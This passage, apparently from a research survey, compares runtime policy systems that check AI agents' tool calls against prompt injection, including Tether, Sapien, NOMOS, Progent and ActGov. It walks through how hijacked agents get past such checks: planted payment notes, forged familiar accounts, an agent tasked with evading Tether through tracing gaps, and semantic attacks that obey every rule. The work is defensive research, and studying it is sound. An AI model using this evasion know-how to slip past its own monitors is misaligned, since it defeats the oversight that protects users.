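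Tether's language cannot express the refund policy. If the agent ran a script that contacted the bank directly, the monitor would receive the destination, but its general actions have no field for the payee or the amount, so it could not tell Anna's refund from the thief's. A developer could give the agent a send_money tool governed by one of the earlier kinds of rule, and use Tether to prevent shell commands from reaching the bank.

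Tether also has to infer some data flows. System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether any of the first file ended up in the second, so Tether assumes that it did. This avoids missing a leak, but a search through every file in a folder can make the agent look as though it has read all the secrets there.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer. They proved, for example, that under their test policy no permitted sequence of actions, however long, can bring Secret data into the agent's context if the context starts without any. The proof covers the general actions that Isolate reports, so its conclusion may not apply to the real computer if Isolate misclassifies a copy as another action. They therefore tested Isolate separately by generating chains of file operations with known results,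 carrying out each step by a randomly chosen method, and comparing Tether's output with the known results.

Tether doesn't trace all activity. Tracing stops when the main command ends, so a program left running in the background needs a separate rule or an outright ban. Tether blocks certain fast methods of moving data that avoid the usual system calls. The prototype can read encrypted web traffic only for simulated sites, and it doesn't track data through a database.

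### Which zero-days each kind can address

All these systems handle new wording (case b) most easily, except where a language model may read the attacker's text, as in Progent's policy updates and Sapien's semantic predicates and deferred parts.

A new channel or chain of steps (case c) is harder to handle. Labels help because they follow the data, so a policy author doesn't have to predict the data's route as long as its final exit passes through the checkpoint. Sapien can refuse a new chain because the chain departs from the expected sequence. For harms that nobody considered (case d), the main protection is to refuse actions by default.

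Rules on tool calls mostly don't cover software flaws (case a). Tether can help if the flawed or malicious code runs inside its sandbox. If an agent's script had loaded the poisoned LiteLLM package there, the system calls would have shown a program reading credentials and contacting an unfamiliar address. Tether would not have observed the package if it had run inside the harness.

The entries in the last column follow from the designs, not from tests, and assume that the attacker cannot bypass the checkpoint.

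| Kind of rule | What it sees | What it must trust | Zero-day cases it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call rules (AgentSpec, Progent) | The proposed tool and its arguments; AgentSpec's conditions can also read the history | Accurate tool descriptions; in Progent, whoever approves expansions | (b) if safe arguments are known in advance; some of (d) if the policy refuses by default |
| Planned data flow (CaMeL) | The plan and the origin of each value | The planning model, the interpreter and the origin labels | (b); (c) if labelled data leaves through a tool call |
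| Event graph (FORGE) | Recorded events and what may have influenced them | Complete links, accurate facts and correct starting labels | (b); (c) if every step is recorded; some of (d) if the policy refuses by default |
| Sequence rules (Sapien) | Earlier calls, their results and the proposed call | The model that writes the policy, and the tools' results | (b); (c) if the new chain leaves the permitted sequence; some of (d) |
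| Observed effects (Tether) | Files, programs and network destinations that a command used | The operating system, tracing, proxy, Isolate and file labels | (b); (c) through files and scripts; (a) if the flawed code runs in the sandbox |

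## Who writes the rules, and what happens when they are wrong?

The refund policy works because somebody wrote it for refund requests. If the user asks the same agent to summarise an inbox, any send_money call would be theft. Tiffany and colleagues use these two requests to show why a fixed policy doesn't suit a general-purpose agent. A policy that always permits send_money would allow theft during the inbox summary, and one that always forbids it would block legitimate refunds. An agent that only handles airline bookings avoids this problem because its developers know its tools and tasks in advance. They can write rules that hold for every request, such as never cancelling a trip after departure.

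In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) found that fixed policies could be too strict or too permissive for an agent that managed files and email. When the policy blocked every change, the agent completed none of the 20 tasks. When the policy blocked only deletion, the agent completed about 12, but it also followed instructions in a planted message to forward security emails.

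Rules can come from people, written policy documents, the user's request or records of normal behavior. The source determines who could corrupt the rules and what the rules are likely to miss.

### Rules that people write

An attacker can corrupt a hand-written policy only by influencing its author or editing the policy file. A hijacked agent can do neither if the policy is stored out of its reach. The greater danger is that the author overlooks something.

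In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) wrote rules by hand for an airline agent and a retail agent to check the results of their automatic system. An audit of recorded tool calls found three violations that the retail rules had missed: a refund to the wrong card and two exchanges of an item for itself. The airline rules were too strict and blocked all flight changes on basic economy tickets, including cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allowed.

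These mistakes concerned situations that the policies already covered. A policy author is even less likely to have written a specific rule for a harm that nobody has considered. The policy can require the user's approval for anything unusual, but Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that people tire of such requests and end up granting too much.

### Rules compiled from documents

Many companies already have written procedures. NOMOS turns such a document into rules, each of which blocks certain tools either while a condition holds or until it does. It works in four steps:

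1. Software splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing from a list of conditions that a person prepared. It does this five times.
3. Fixed checks compare each proposed rule with the available tools and their parameters, and repair or reject rules that cannot work. A majority vote across the five attempts removes unstable proposals.
4. NOMOS saves the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

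The monitor enforces the rules without using a language model. It checks each call against facts from tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the agent's claims. If a payment note convinces the agent that the user has approved a transfer, the monitor still has no record of approval.

The checks in step 3 are essential because the model sometimes writes rules that cannot work. For example, one retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules for structural faults. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks and the vote, and 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

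A rule can pass these checks and still mean the wrong thing. In a trial for a telecoms company's agent, a clause required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replaying ordinary conversations exposes rules that are too strict but is much less likely to expose ones that are too weak, because the recordings may contain nothing the rule should have stopped.

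Anyone who can edit the document can corrupt the policy, and an attacker may also be able to manipulate the facts the policy relies on. The banking policy that Yu and colleagues wrote for AgentDojo allows payments to any account in the user's transaction history. The stranger who sent one cent is in that history, so a hijacked agent could send the stranger any amount. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but AgentDojo cannot test it because its attackers can alter the text of existing payments but not create new ones. The policy could close this gap by allowing payments only to accounts that the user has previously paid.

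A compiled policy also lacks rules for situations the document's writers didn't foresee, and the compiler may miss some of what they wrote. NOMOS proposed rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) also starts from documents, but it uses a language model to do the checking. First, a model extracts rules from an application's design documents and sorts them into a "policy tree" of acceptable and unacceptable inputs and outputs. Software turns the tree into a prompt with examples, and a security engineer reviews it. Another model then uses the prompt to judge each input and output. For a human resources assistant, for example, the checking model should accept a request to update an address but reject a message that contains the address itself.

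The best model found 53 per cent of the rules that engineers had identified for the human resources application, and 19 per cent of those for a security application. As the judge, GPT-4o classified 70 to 73 per cent of inputs and 68 to 71 per cent of outputs correctly. Newer models would probably do better, but the judge still reads the attacker's text, so new wording may defeat it even when the policy is right. Kholkar and Ahuja present the judge as a first line of defence, with people reviewing ambiguous cases.

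### How many requirements can become rules?

Compilation needs a document with specific requirements. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) looked for such requirements in 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents with tools. They found that 49 gave the agent no security or safety policy, and another 19 set only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Together these make up 85 per cent. Seven had requirements specific enough to verify, and five were unclear.

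Some of the unstated expectations were also inconsistent. One benchmark had two tasks with almost the same question about whether a sales lead was qualified. The expected response was a refusal on privacy grounds in one task and an answer in the other, so no single rule could satisfy both. The 85 per cent figure applies to research benchmarks, and companies may specify their own agents' behavior more carefully.

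Hong and colleagues then counted how many specific requirements ordinary program code could enforce. They used the policies of τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, and CAR-bench, which tests in-car assistants. They treated each sentence as a possible requirement and left out those that only gave information or did not concern the agent's behavior. To include medicine, they added MedAgentBench, which tests medical-records assistants. That benchmark had no security policy, so they had language models write one.

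A requirement counted as enforceable if at least one of six methods could enforce it. The methods included checking a call's arguments, requiring a fixed confirmation step and tracking where information goes.

| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench (model-written) | 57 | 34 | 60% |
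| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 written requirements. The total depends heavily on the medical policy, and without it the share would be about 86 per cent. Because these figures count requirements rather than attacks, they don't show how many zero-days the rules would stop.

The requirements that code could not enforce mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. In τ²-Bench, for example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code can enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". But this would also block compensation for a customer who asked for "some money back".

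In all five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the whole agent, rather than for single tasks, the agent had a narrow purpose. Hong and colleagues therefore favour narrow agents with fixed rules. They object to having a model write a policy for each task because security would then depend on a model's reliability again. But without model-written policies, a general-purpose agent needs either a fixed policy that fits few tasks well or a user who writes new rules for every request.

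### Rules generated from the user's request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context that the developer has marked as trusted. If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might allow emails only from Alice, to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line. It would forbid deletion, since the task doesn't require it. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

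In the 20-task test, the agent completed 12 tasks on average with Conseca and 14 with no policy. Conseca blocked the agent from forwarding security emails unless the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and its tasks were invented, so it is only an early sign that the approach works.

The policy generator is itself a language model, so planted text could mislead it just as it misleads the agent. If the stranger's payment note reached the generator, the generator might write a policy that allows payments to the thief, and the monitor would then enforce that policy. Sapien's generator therefore receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The monitor still reads the bank's records when it checks a payment, so the note can supply data for the monitor's test. The note cannot change the test itself, because the generator has already written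 it.

This isolation leaves other ways to corrupt the policy. An attacker who controls the user's session can change the request, and a dishonest supplier can write misleading documentation for a tool. Tiffany and colleagues assume that neither happens. Conseca also depends on the developer's choice of trusted context. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address is long enough to contain an instruction. Their prototype trusted file names, which could be risky if a website can choose the name of a file it saves to the user's Downloads folder. More context helps the generator write a more accurate policy, but also gives attackers more places to hide instructions.

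The generator also has to predict what the task will involve before it sees the data. It can't do this well if the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. A vague request can make the policy too permissive. If the user says "reply to Bob" and two people called Bob have written, a Sapien policy may allow a reply to either, even if one is an attacker.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises another objection to Conseca, which is that a hijacked agent could predict the policy and combine individually permitted actions into a harmful sequence. Sapien's rules about the order and results of earlier calls make this harder, but only if the generated policy excludes the harmful sequence.

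### Rewriting rules during a task

Progent's policy updates give attackers a way to influence the policy that isolation would block, because the model that proposes the updates reads tool results, and an attacker may have written some of that text. Requiring approval for expansions limits the damage, but a planted note might still lead the model to withdraw permission for Anna's refund. The first policy may also be too broad if the user's request leaves out important details.

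Yu and colleagues ran Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and sixteen attacks succeeded. Twelve occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account, and the other four occurred in refund tasks. A policy based on the request could not restrict the recipient, so it allowed payments to the attacker's account.

NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker in those tasks because its rule on recipients came from the policy document and applied however the user phrased the request. But it also blocked a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only in the bill. Progent is a rival to Yu and colleagues' own system, and they used a fairly small model to write Progent's policies. A stronger model might have written tighter ones.

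### Rules learned from recorded behavior

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from an agent's past activity. During a trial period, software records which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs. AgentGuardian then permits only the transitions between tools that appeared in the recordings. It also groups similar inputs and generalises each group into a pattern. In one example, a research agent could read only text files in two folders, and only between 07:33 and 20:25, because it had done that during the trial.

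Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications after it had learned from 60 normal runs of each. It missed 2 of 20 harmful or misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 normal ones. Half of those rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times. When it learned from only 10 recorded runs, its pattern for a file-writing tool accepted any text.

An attacker who is active during the trial can get harmful behavior into the policy. Abaev and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and suggest removing rare inputs or having staff review them. Periodic updates would give an attacker more chances to add harmful behavior unless someone checked the new recordings too.

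Like anomaly detection, the method has trouble with new but legitimate work. If the refund agent had only ever paid people in one country, the learned rules might block its first foreign refund. They could also miss a new attack that follows a familiar sequence with familiar-looking inputs. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that patterns cannot reliably distinguish harmless from hostile instructions in free text.

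### An attack allowed and a booking refused

Yu and colleagues traced one successful attack to a compiled rule that was weaker than the written policy clause it came from. The clause allowed a travel agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some kind of change. In the test, the user had asked the agent to send an email, which satisfied the rule. The agent then followed planted instructions and created an event about booking a room at the Riverside View Hotel.

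The structural checks could not detect this error because the rule worked as written. When Yu and colleagues compiled the same policy separately, they got a rule that checked the event's title and would have refused the call. The attack therefore succeeded partly because of random variation in the model's output. A person comparing the rule with the policy clause it came from could have noticed the difference.

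Sapien made the opposite error when it blocked a legitimate hotel booking. The user asked for "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", and the generated rule allowed only the name in the user's request. The generator could not have checked the stored name, because Sapien isolates it from such data to protect it from planted instructions.

A looser rule could accept any stored name that appears within the user's wording. This would have allowed the booking, but also a booking at a fake hotel listed as "Luxury Hotel".

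## How many attacks do these systems stop in tests, and at what cost?

The calendar event that NOMOS allowed and the hotel booking that Sapien refused are single cases. Tests measure how often each kind of error occurs, but the results depend on which attacks the testers chose, and testers can't include future zero-days.

### What a test can show about unseen attacks

The simplest test runs a fixed set of attacks against the protected agent and counts how many succeed. If none of n attacks succeeds, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3/n. A system that stops all 48 attacks in a test could therefore still let through up to about 6 per cent of attacks, and one that stops all 344 could let through up to about 0.9 per cent. The formula assumes that future attacks come from the same population as the tested ones, so it gives no limit for attacks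 unlike any in the set.

Planting text in front of a live agent also tests the model and the policy together. If the model ignores the text, it never proposes a harmful call and the policy has nothing to block. When *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a defence, only 3 to 11 per cent of the injections succeeded, which left few cases where a policy could make a difference.

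Some researchers replay recorded runs instead of running the agent live. They feed each recorded tool call to the monitor and note which calls it would have refused. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it cannot show whether the agent would have finished the user's task after a refusal, or whether a hijacked agent would have tried something else.

The analytical defence rate, which assumes the agent has been hijacked, covers unseen wordings (case b) and new chains of tool calls (part of case c), but only for the goals the testers listed. If the testers had not thought of a stranger making the agent refund a year's payments, that harm (case d) would not affect the score.

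### Sapien against a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues used the analytical design for Sapien, which uses each user request to generate a policy governing sequences of tool calls. Most of their assumptions favour the attacker. The attacker chooses every tool call, every check by a language model gives the answer the attacker wants, and any deferred part of a policy permits everything if it draws on the attacker's text. But they also assume that the policy generator follows its instructions, that tools match their documentation and that no call bypasses the checkpoint, so the test doesn't cover software flaws (case a).

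For each pairing of a user task with an attacker goal, they decided the outcome as follows:

1. If the policy forbids a tool that the goal requires, the attack fails.
2. If the policy allows the example attack that AgentDojo supplies, the attack succeeds.
3. If neither applies, another agent receives the policy and the goal and searches for a permitted sequence that works. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
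4. People judge the remaining cases.

Because of steps 3 and 4, some goals counted as blocked may still be reachable. The search agent or the reviewers may have missed a way to reach them.

For comparison, a language model generated an allow-list of tool names for each task. The team tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash). In each run, the same model wrote the policy and acted as the agent. Without a policy, the defence rate is zero by definition, since nothing restrains a hijacked agent.

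| Benchmark | Pairings per model | Models | Blocked by allow-list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 949 | All four | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks | 212 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks | 40 | All four | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon has 108 tasks, many of which take dozens of turns, and more than 600 tools from 32 applications. The long tasks and large number of tools make it harder to write a tight policy, but the choice of attacker goals probably affects the results more. Many AgentDojo goals need a tool that the user's task does not, so even a policy that only lists allowed tool names blocks more than four fifths of them.

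Toolathlon didn't include attacker goals, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote one or two for each task and aimed them at the tools and data the task already used. In one task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The agent writes to the same file with the same tool whether or not it has been hijacked. The AgentDojo figure is therefore closer to what a defender could expect when the attacker's goal is unrelated to the task, and the Toolathlon figure is closer when the attacker wants to corrupt the task itself.

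Sapien only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. On AgentDojo, agents using it finished 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy and fewer with the allow-lists. The allow-list generator often withheld a sensitive tool because it couldn't restrict the tool's arguments, whereas Sapien could permit the tool for one narrow use. These runs had no attacker, so they don't show how many of the user's tasks an agent would complete during an attack.

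The delay is more noticeable. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. On Toolathlon the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds, about 24 per cent. Generating the policy takes most of the extra time, while a check that uses only ordinary code takes less than a millisecond. The delay is proportionally smaller on longer tasks. On Toolathlon the policy also seemed to guide the agent, which needed about 20 per cent fewer turns on tasks that it completed both with and without Sapien.

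Recovery from a refusal also depended on the task. On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84 per cent of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, the agent followed only 17 of 54 refusals with an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 runs with a refusal failed. Refusals there mostly blocked the one action the task required, such as changing a scheduled payment, so the agent had no other way to complete it.

### Live attacks on NOMOS and ActGov

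Yu and colleagues exposed a working agent to AgentDojo's injections. They ran all 144 pairings of user tasks and injections in the banking suite twice, once with NOMOS's rules compiled from a written policy and once with Progent's automatic policies. Both runs used the same 26-billion-parameter open-weight model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed with no attack |
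|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With only 16 user tasks, the difference between Progent and NOMOS in the last column could be due to chance. The attack results support the argument for general rules, because three rules covered all nine of the suite's attacker goals. For seven of the goals, the outcome depended on whether the user had named the account or other target that the call would change. A tenth goal of the same type probably wouldn't have needed a new rule.

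The result of zero successful attacks leaves out some harm. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent made a payment that the injection had demanded, but sent it to someone the user had paid before. AgentDojo did not count these payments as successful attacks because the money never reached the attacker, though the user would still have lost it.

On the travel suite, AgentDojo reported that 3.6 per cent of attacks succeeded, but only 0.7 per cent did so through a tool call that NOMOS had allowed. The others needed only a particular sentence in the agent's answer to count as successful. Both rates were zero on the Slack and workspace suites. Without one of the compiler's checks, however, 14.3 per cent of attacks on the Slack suite succeeded through an executed call.

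A second agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave similar results. No banking attack succeeded under NOMOS, and at most 1.4 per cent of attacks on any other suite succeeded through an executed call. Without a defence, up to 60.7 per cent succeeded on those suites. NOMOS decides in microseconds because it doesn't call a language model while the agent works.

ActGov, which Zhang and colleagues built, uses a language model to sort the context of each call into fixed categories, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. It then applies fixed rules to decide whether to allow the call. The team developed the rules, with human review, on half of the attack pairings in each of two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and tested them on the other half. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from outside text more often than AgentDojo's do.

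With ActGov, no AgentDojo attack in the test half succeeded against any of four models, whereas 3 to 7 per cent succeeded without a defence. On AgentDyn, ActGov reduced the success rate from 4–11 per cent to below 1 per cent. When there was no attack, ActGov lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo and by up to 17 points on AgentDyn. The test half used new pairings of user tasks with attacker goals, but the goals themselves may not all have been new, because the same goal can appear with different user tasks in both halves.

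The team also tested each set of rules on the other benchmark, which better imitates unfamiliar conditions. No attack succeeded in either test, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. With the AgentDojo rules, it completed only 10 per cent of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 77 per cent without a defence. With the AgentDyn rules, it completed 22 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 88 per cent without a defence. In unfamiliar situations, the rules mostly blocked the agent's actions, which prevented the attacks but also most of the legitimate work.

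### When rivals run the tests

Each system's main results come from its own developers, including those for Sapien, NOMOS, ActGov and Tether. Progent and CaMeL are useful exceptions because competing teams have also run them.

According to Yu and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that automatic policies cut AgentDojo's attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent and lowered utility by about 3 percentage points. In Yu and colleagues' own banking test, utility fell by 16.7 points. Zhang and colleagues found that at most 0.8 per cent of AgentDojo attacks got past Progent, but that the share of tasks agents completed fell by 6 to 35 points. On AgentDyn, agents using Progent completed only 3 to 22 per cent of tasks. All three teams found that Progent stops most attacks, but they disagree about how much legitimate work it also stops. The model that generates the policies may explain much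 of the difference.

Results for CaMeL differ more widely. In its developers' main result, agents completed 77 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it, although the drop ranged from 3 to 32 points across models. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents with CaMeL completed 18 to 31 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and none of the AgentDyn tasks. These low scores may partly reflect poor tuning, because Zhang and colleagues had to adapt CaMeL to their test software and, as rivals, had little reason to tune it well. But AgentDyn also has many open-ended tasks, which a fixed plan like CaMeL's handles badly.

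### Replayed attacks on Tether

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope. It also blocked something in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, a false-positive rate of 4.7 per cent (2.3 per cent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0 per cent on LinuxArena).

A run is "in scope" if every action in it took place in the foreground and Tether could both trace the action and represent it in its policy language. This excludes runs with background processes or database queries, and attacks that depend on the meaning of permitted content, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. The team also left out runs they could not replay faithfully.

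The results exclude many runs. Sistla and colleagues judge that a language model would have to inspect the content of 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs. With a stricter policy that bans background processes and database access, Tether could intercept another 36.3 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5 per cent of LinuxArena runs. But ordinary coding work needs both, so in many of these cases Tether would block a harmless run or have to ask the user.

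A language model drafted the policy, and the team refined it over several rounds by running it on benchmark traces. They set the labels for each task without using the attackers' goals, but a policy not refined this way may well block more harmless work or miss more attacks.

Most of the 74 false positives were disputable. In 50, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it had contacted an undeclared website. The other 17 came from broad searches that happened to open secret files. If 1 run in 10,000 were hostile, as assumed earlier for detectors, only about 0.2 per cent of Tether's alarms would be for real attacks, even if it caught every attack.

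Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Claude Code that uses a language model to review proposed commands. Auto Mode caught 91.6 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of harmless runs. When it also received Tether's policy, it caught 89.2 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5 per cent of harmless runs, fewer than Tether did. It failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only attacks that Tether can represent. A language model might catch some of the excluded attacks that depend on meaning.

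### Generic rules and known patterns

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five generic rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. To test them, they replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against rules about order and time.

The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8 per cent of 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark whose attacks reach a harmful outcome through steps that look harmless individually. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. On the banking suite, they flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because a banking agent's legitimate tasks also involve making payments.

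Much of this imprecision came from the recordings, because AgentDojo gives the agent one user message and no later chance to ask for approval. A rule that requires approval therefore flags every risky action. A narrower rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account records. It reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44 to 24 per cent, but also reduced detection from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent.

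Across the AgentDojo attacks, a generic rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of cases and at that call in 17.7 per cent, which is still early enough if the monitor checks calls before they run. Kekatos and colleagues never re-ran an agent, so they measured how often alarms fired but not how many attacks would be prevented or how many tasks would fail.

Aegis works more like a signature detector, although it examines tool calls instead of incoming text. It searches each call's arguments for 22 patterns of known attacks and then applies a policy. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested it on 48 attacks that they had assembled from documented techniques, and it blocked all of them. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six of which were database queries containing a common logical operator. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

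Aegis's 1.2 per cent false-positive rate is per call and Tether's 4.7 per cent is per run, so the two are not comparable. If errors were independent, Aegis would raise at least one false alarm in about 45 per cent of tasks for an agent that made 50 calls per task. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new attack variants. Their test shows that checking calls can be fast but provides almost no evidence about zero-days.

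### Attackers who adapt to the policy

An attacker who knows the rules will look for attacks they permit. Tiffany and colleagues accounted for this by giving their search agent the policy. Yu and colleagues included adaptive conditions on the banking suite, though their comparison with Progent used one standard attack template. Yuan and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, as did Zhang and colleagues.

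Kekatos and colleagues tried to bypass their own rule about payment recipients. Planted text made an attacker's account look familiar in 94 per cent of the runs that a simple version of the rule would have flagged. A stricter version, which relied only on details returned by a lookup the agent had made, withstood all the planted text they tried and detected just as many attacks as before.

Sistla and colleagues instructed an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past Tether, either by leaking a secret file or by changing a protected one. The agent had 10 tasks and up to 15 rounds for each. Against an early version of Tether, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time, mostly by exposing gaps in the software that traces file operations. The team fixed the gaps, and by the third version the agent's success rate was zero.

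A fixed bug stays fixed, an advantage over a detector that the attacker can beat again by rewording the attack. But the test ended once this attacker stopped succeeding, and it discarded any action outside Tether's scope. A stronger attacking model can succeed where a weaker one fails, as Kurakin and colleagues found with prompt injection.

### Checks that raise task success

Policy checks need not reduce how much work an agent completes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied airline tasks from τ²-Bench in which no one attacks the agent. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the written policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket it should not, the tool reports success and the database is left wrong without any error message. Such silent errors made up 78 per cent of the failures they observed.

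Four short checks read the database before each change and refused the change, with a reason, if it broke a rule. With them, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, completed 42.0 per cent of 250 runs, up from 29.6 per cent without them. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The improvement was concentrated in tasks where a check had refused a change, which suggests that the refusals caused it.

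Nearly all the gain came from one check, which tested whether a ticket could be cancelled. It was right all 161 times it fired, whereas another check was right only 5 per cent of the time. The checks added little in a shop domain where the tools already enforce their own rules. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test and treat the result as suggestive.

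Yu and colleagues got a similar result with NOMOS on the same airline tasks. It cut the share of database changes that broke a rule from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent and made the agent more likely to succeed on repeated attempts at the same task. Both results concern mistakes the agent made without being attacked. A check built for reliability may also be unsafe under attack. Reddy and colleagues' software, for example, allows the call if a check crashes, so an attacker who could crash the check would get past it.

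### Use in practice

Security advice to companies has moved towards checking tool calls. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, with three AWS specialists. They call refusing tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for agent security. They say a policy engine should evaluate every call, and a person should approve any high-impact action, regardless of the system's confidence level.

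They also advise against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, fetch the data and send it to an outsider.

The guidance recommends two existing policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, which AWS created. AWS has a commercial interest in Cedar, but the advice is consistent with the older principle of fail-safe defaults. ActGov's results on an unfamiliar benchmark show what can go wrong if a company doesn't update its rules when the agent's work changes. Help Net Security also cites a McKinsey estimate that 80 per cent of organisations have adopted AI and 10 per cent have AI governance, but neither figure measures how many check tool calls.

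Some vendors have gone further than allow-lists. In August 2026, AWS introduced Dogwood, which adds rules about the history of tool calls to Cedar. In October, it introduced Strands Box, a sandbox that uses Dogwood. Two coding agent features, Claude Code's Auto Mode and Codex's Auto-review, instead use a language model to judge proposed actions, so they have some of the same weaknesses as detectors.

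Information-flow control appears to be less available than simpler runtime rules. According to Sistla and colleagues, Dogwood and Strands Box keep a log of events but no lasting labels on files or other data, so their rules can follow information through only a limited number of steps. Cedar and OpenShell, a sandbox with file and network rules, do not track information flow at all. Of the five systems compared, only Tether, a research prototype, fully supports such tracking. Sistla and colleagues built Tether and chose the features to compare, and five systems are too few to measure adoption across an industry. Still, the comparison shows that, by October 2026, a company could get rules about single calls and recent history from a major vendor more easily than labels that follow its data.

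## Which attacks can succeed without breaking any rule?

Sapien's policies blocked most attacks by a hijacked agent, but not all. Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that got through by the reason the policy had admitted them:

| Reason | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic attack | 82.1% | 84% |
| Imprecise policy | 1.8% | 16% |
| Permissive reading | 16.1% | None |

If the AgentDojo shares pool all four models, they describe about 220 attacks out of 3,796.

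A semantic attack does harm through the meaning of the content of a permitted action. In one Toolathlon task, the user wants a walking route across a campus, and the agent saves it in route.txt. The attacker wants the route to pass through dangerous construction zones. A policy can restrict the agent's writes to route.txt, but both the safe route and the dangerous one would satisfy it. To tell them apart, the monitor would need a map of the construction zones and would have to repeat much of the agent's work.

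In some of the semantic attacks, the user had told the agent to follow a document that the attacker could edit, such as a notice. The semantic share may also be too high as a forecast, because the tests assumed that Sapien's language-model checks always fail, and in practice they would probably catch some of these attacks.

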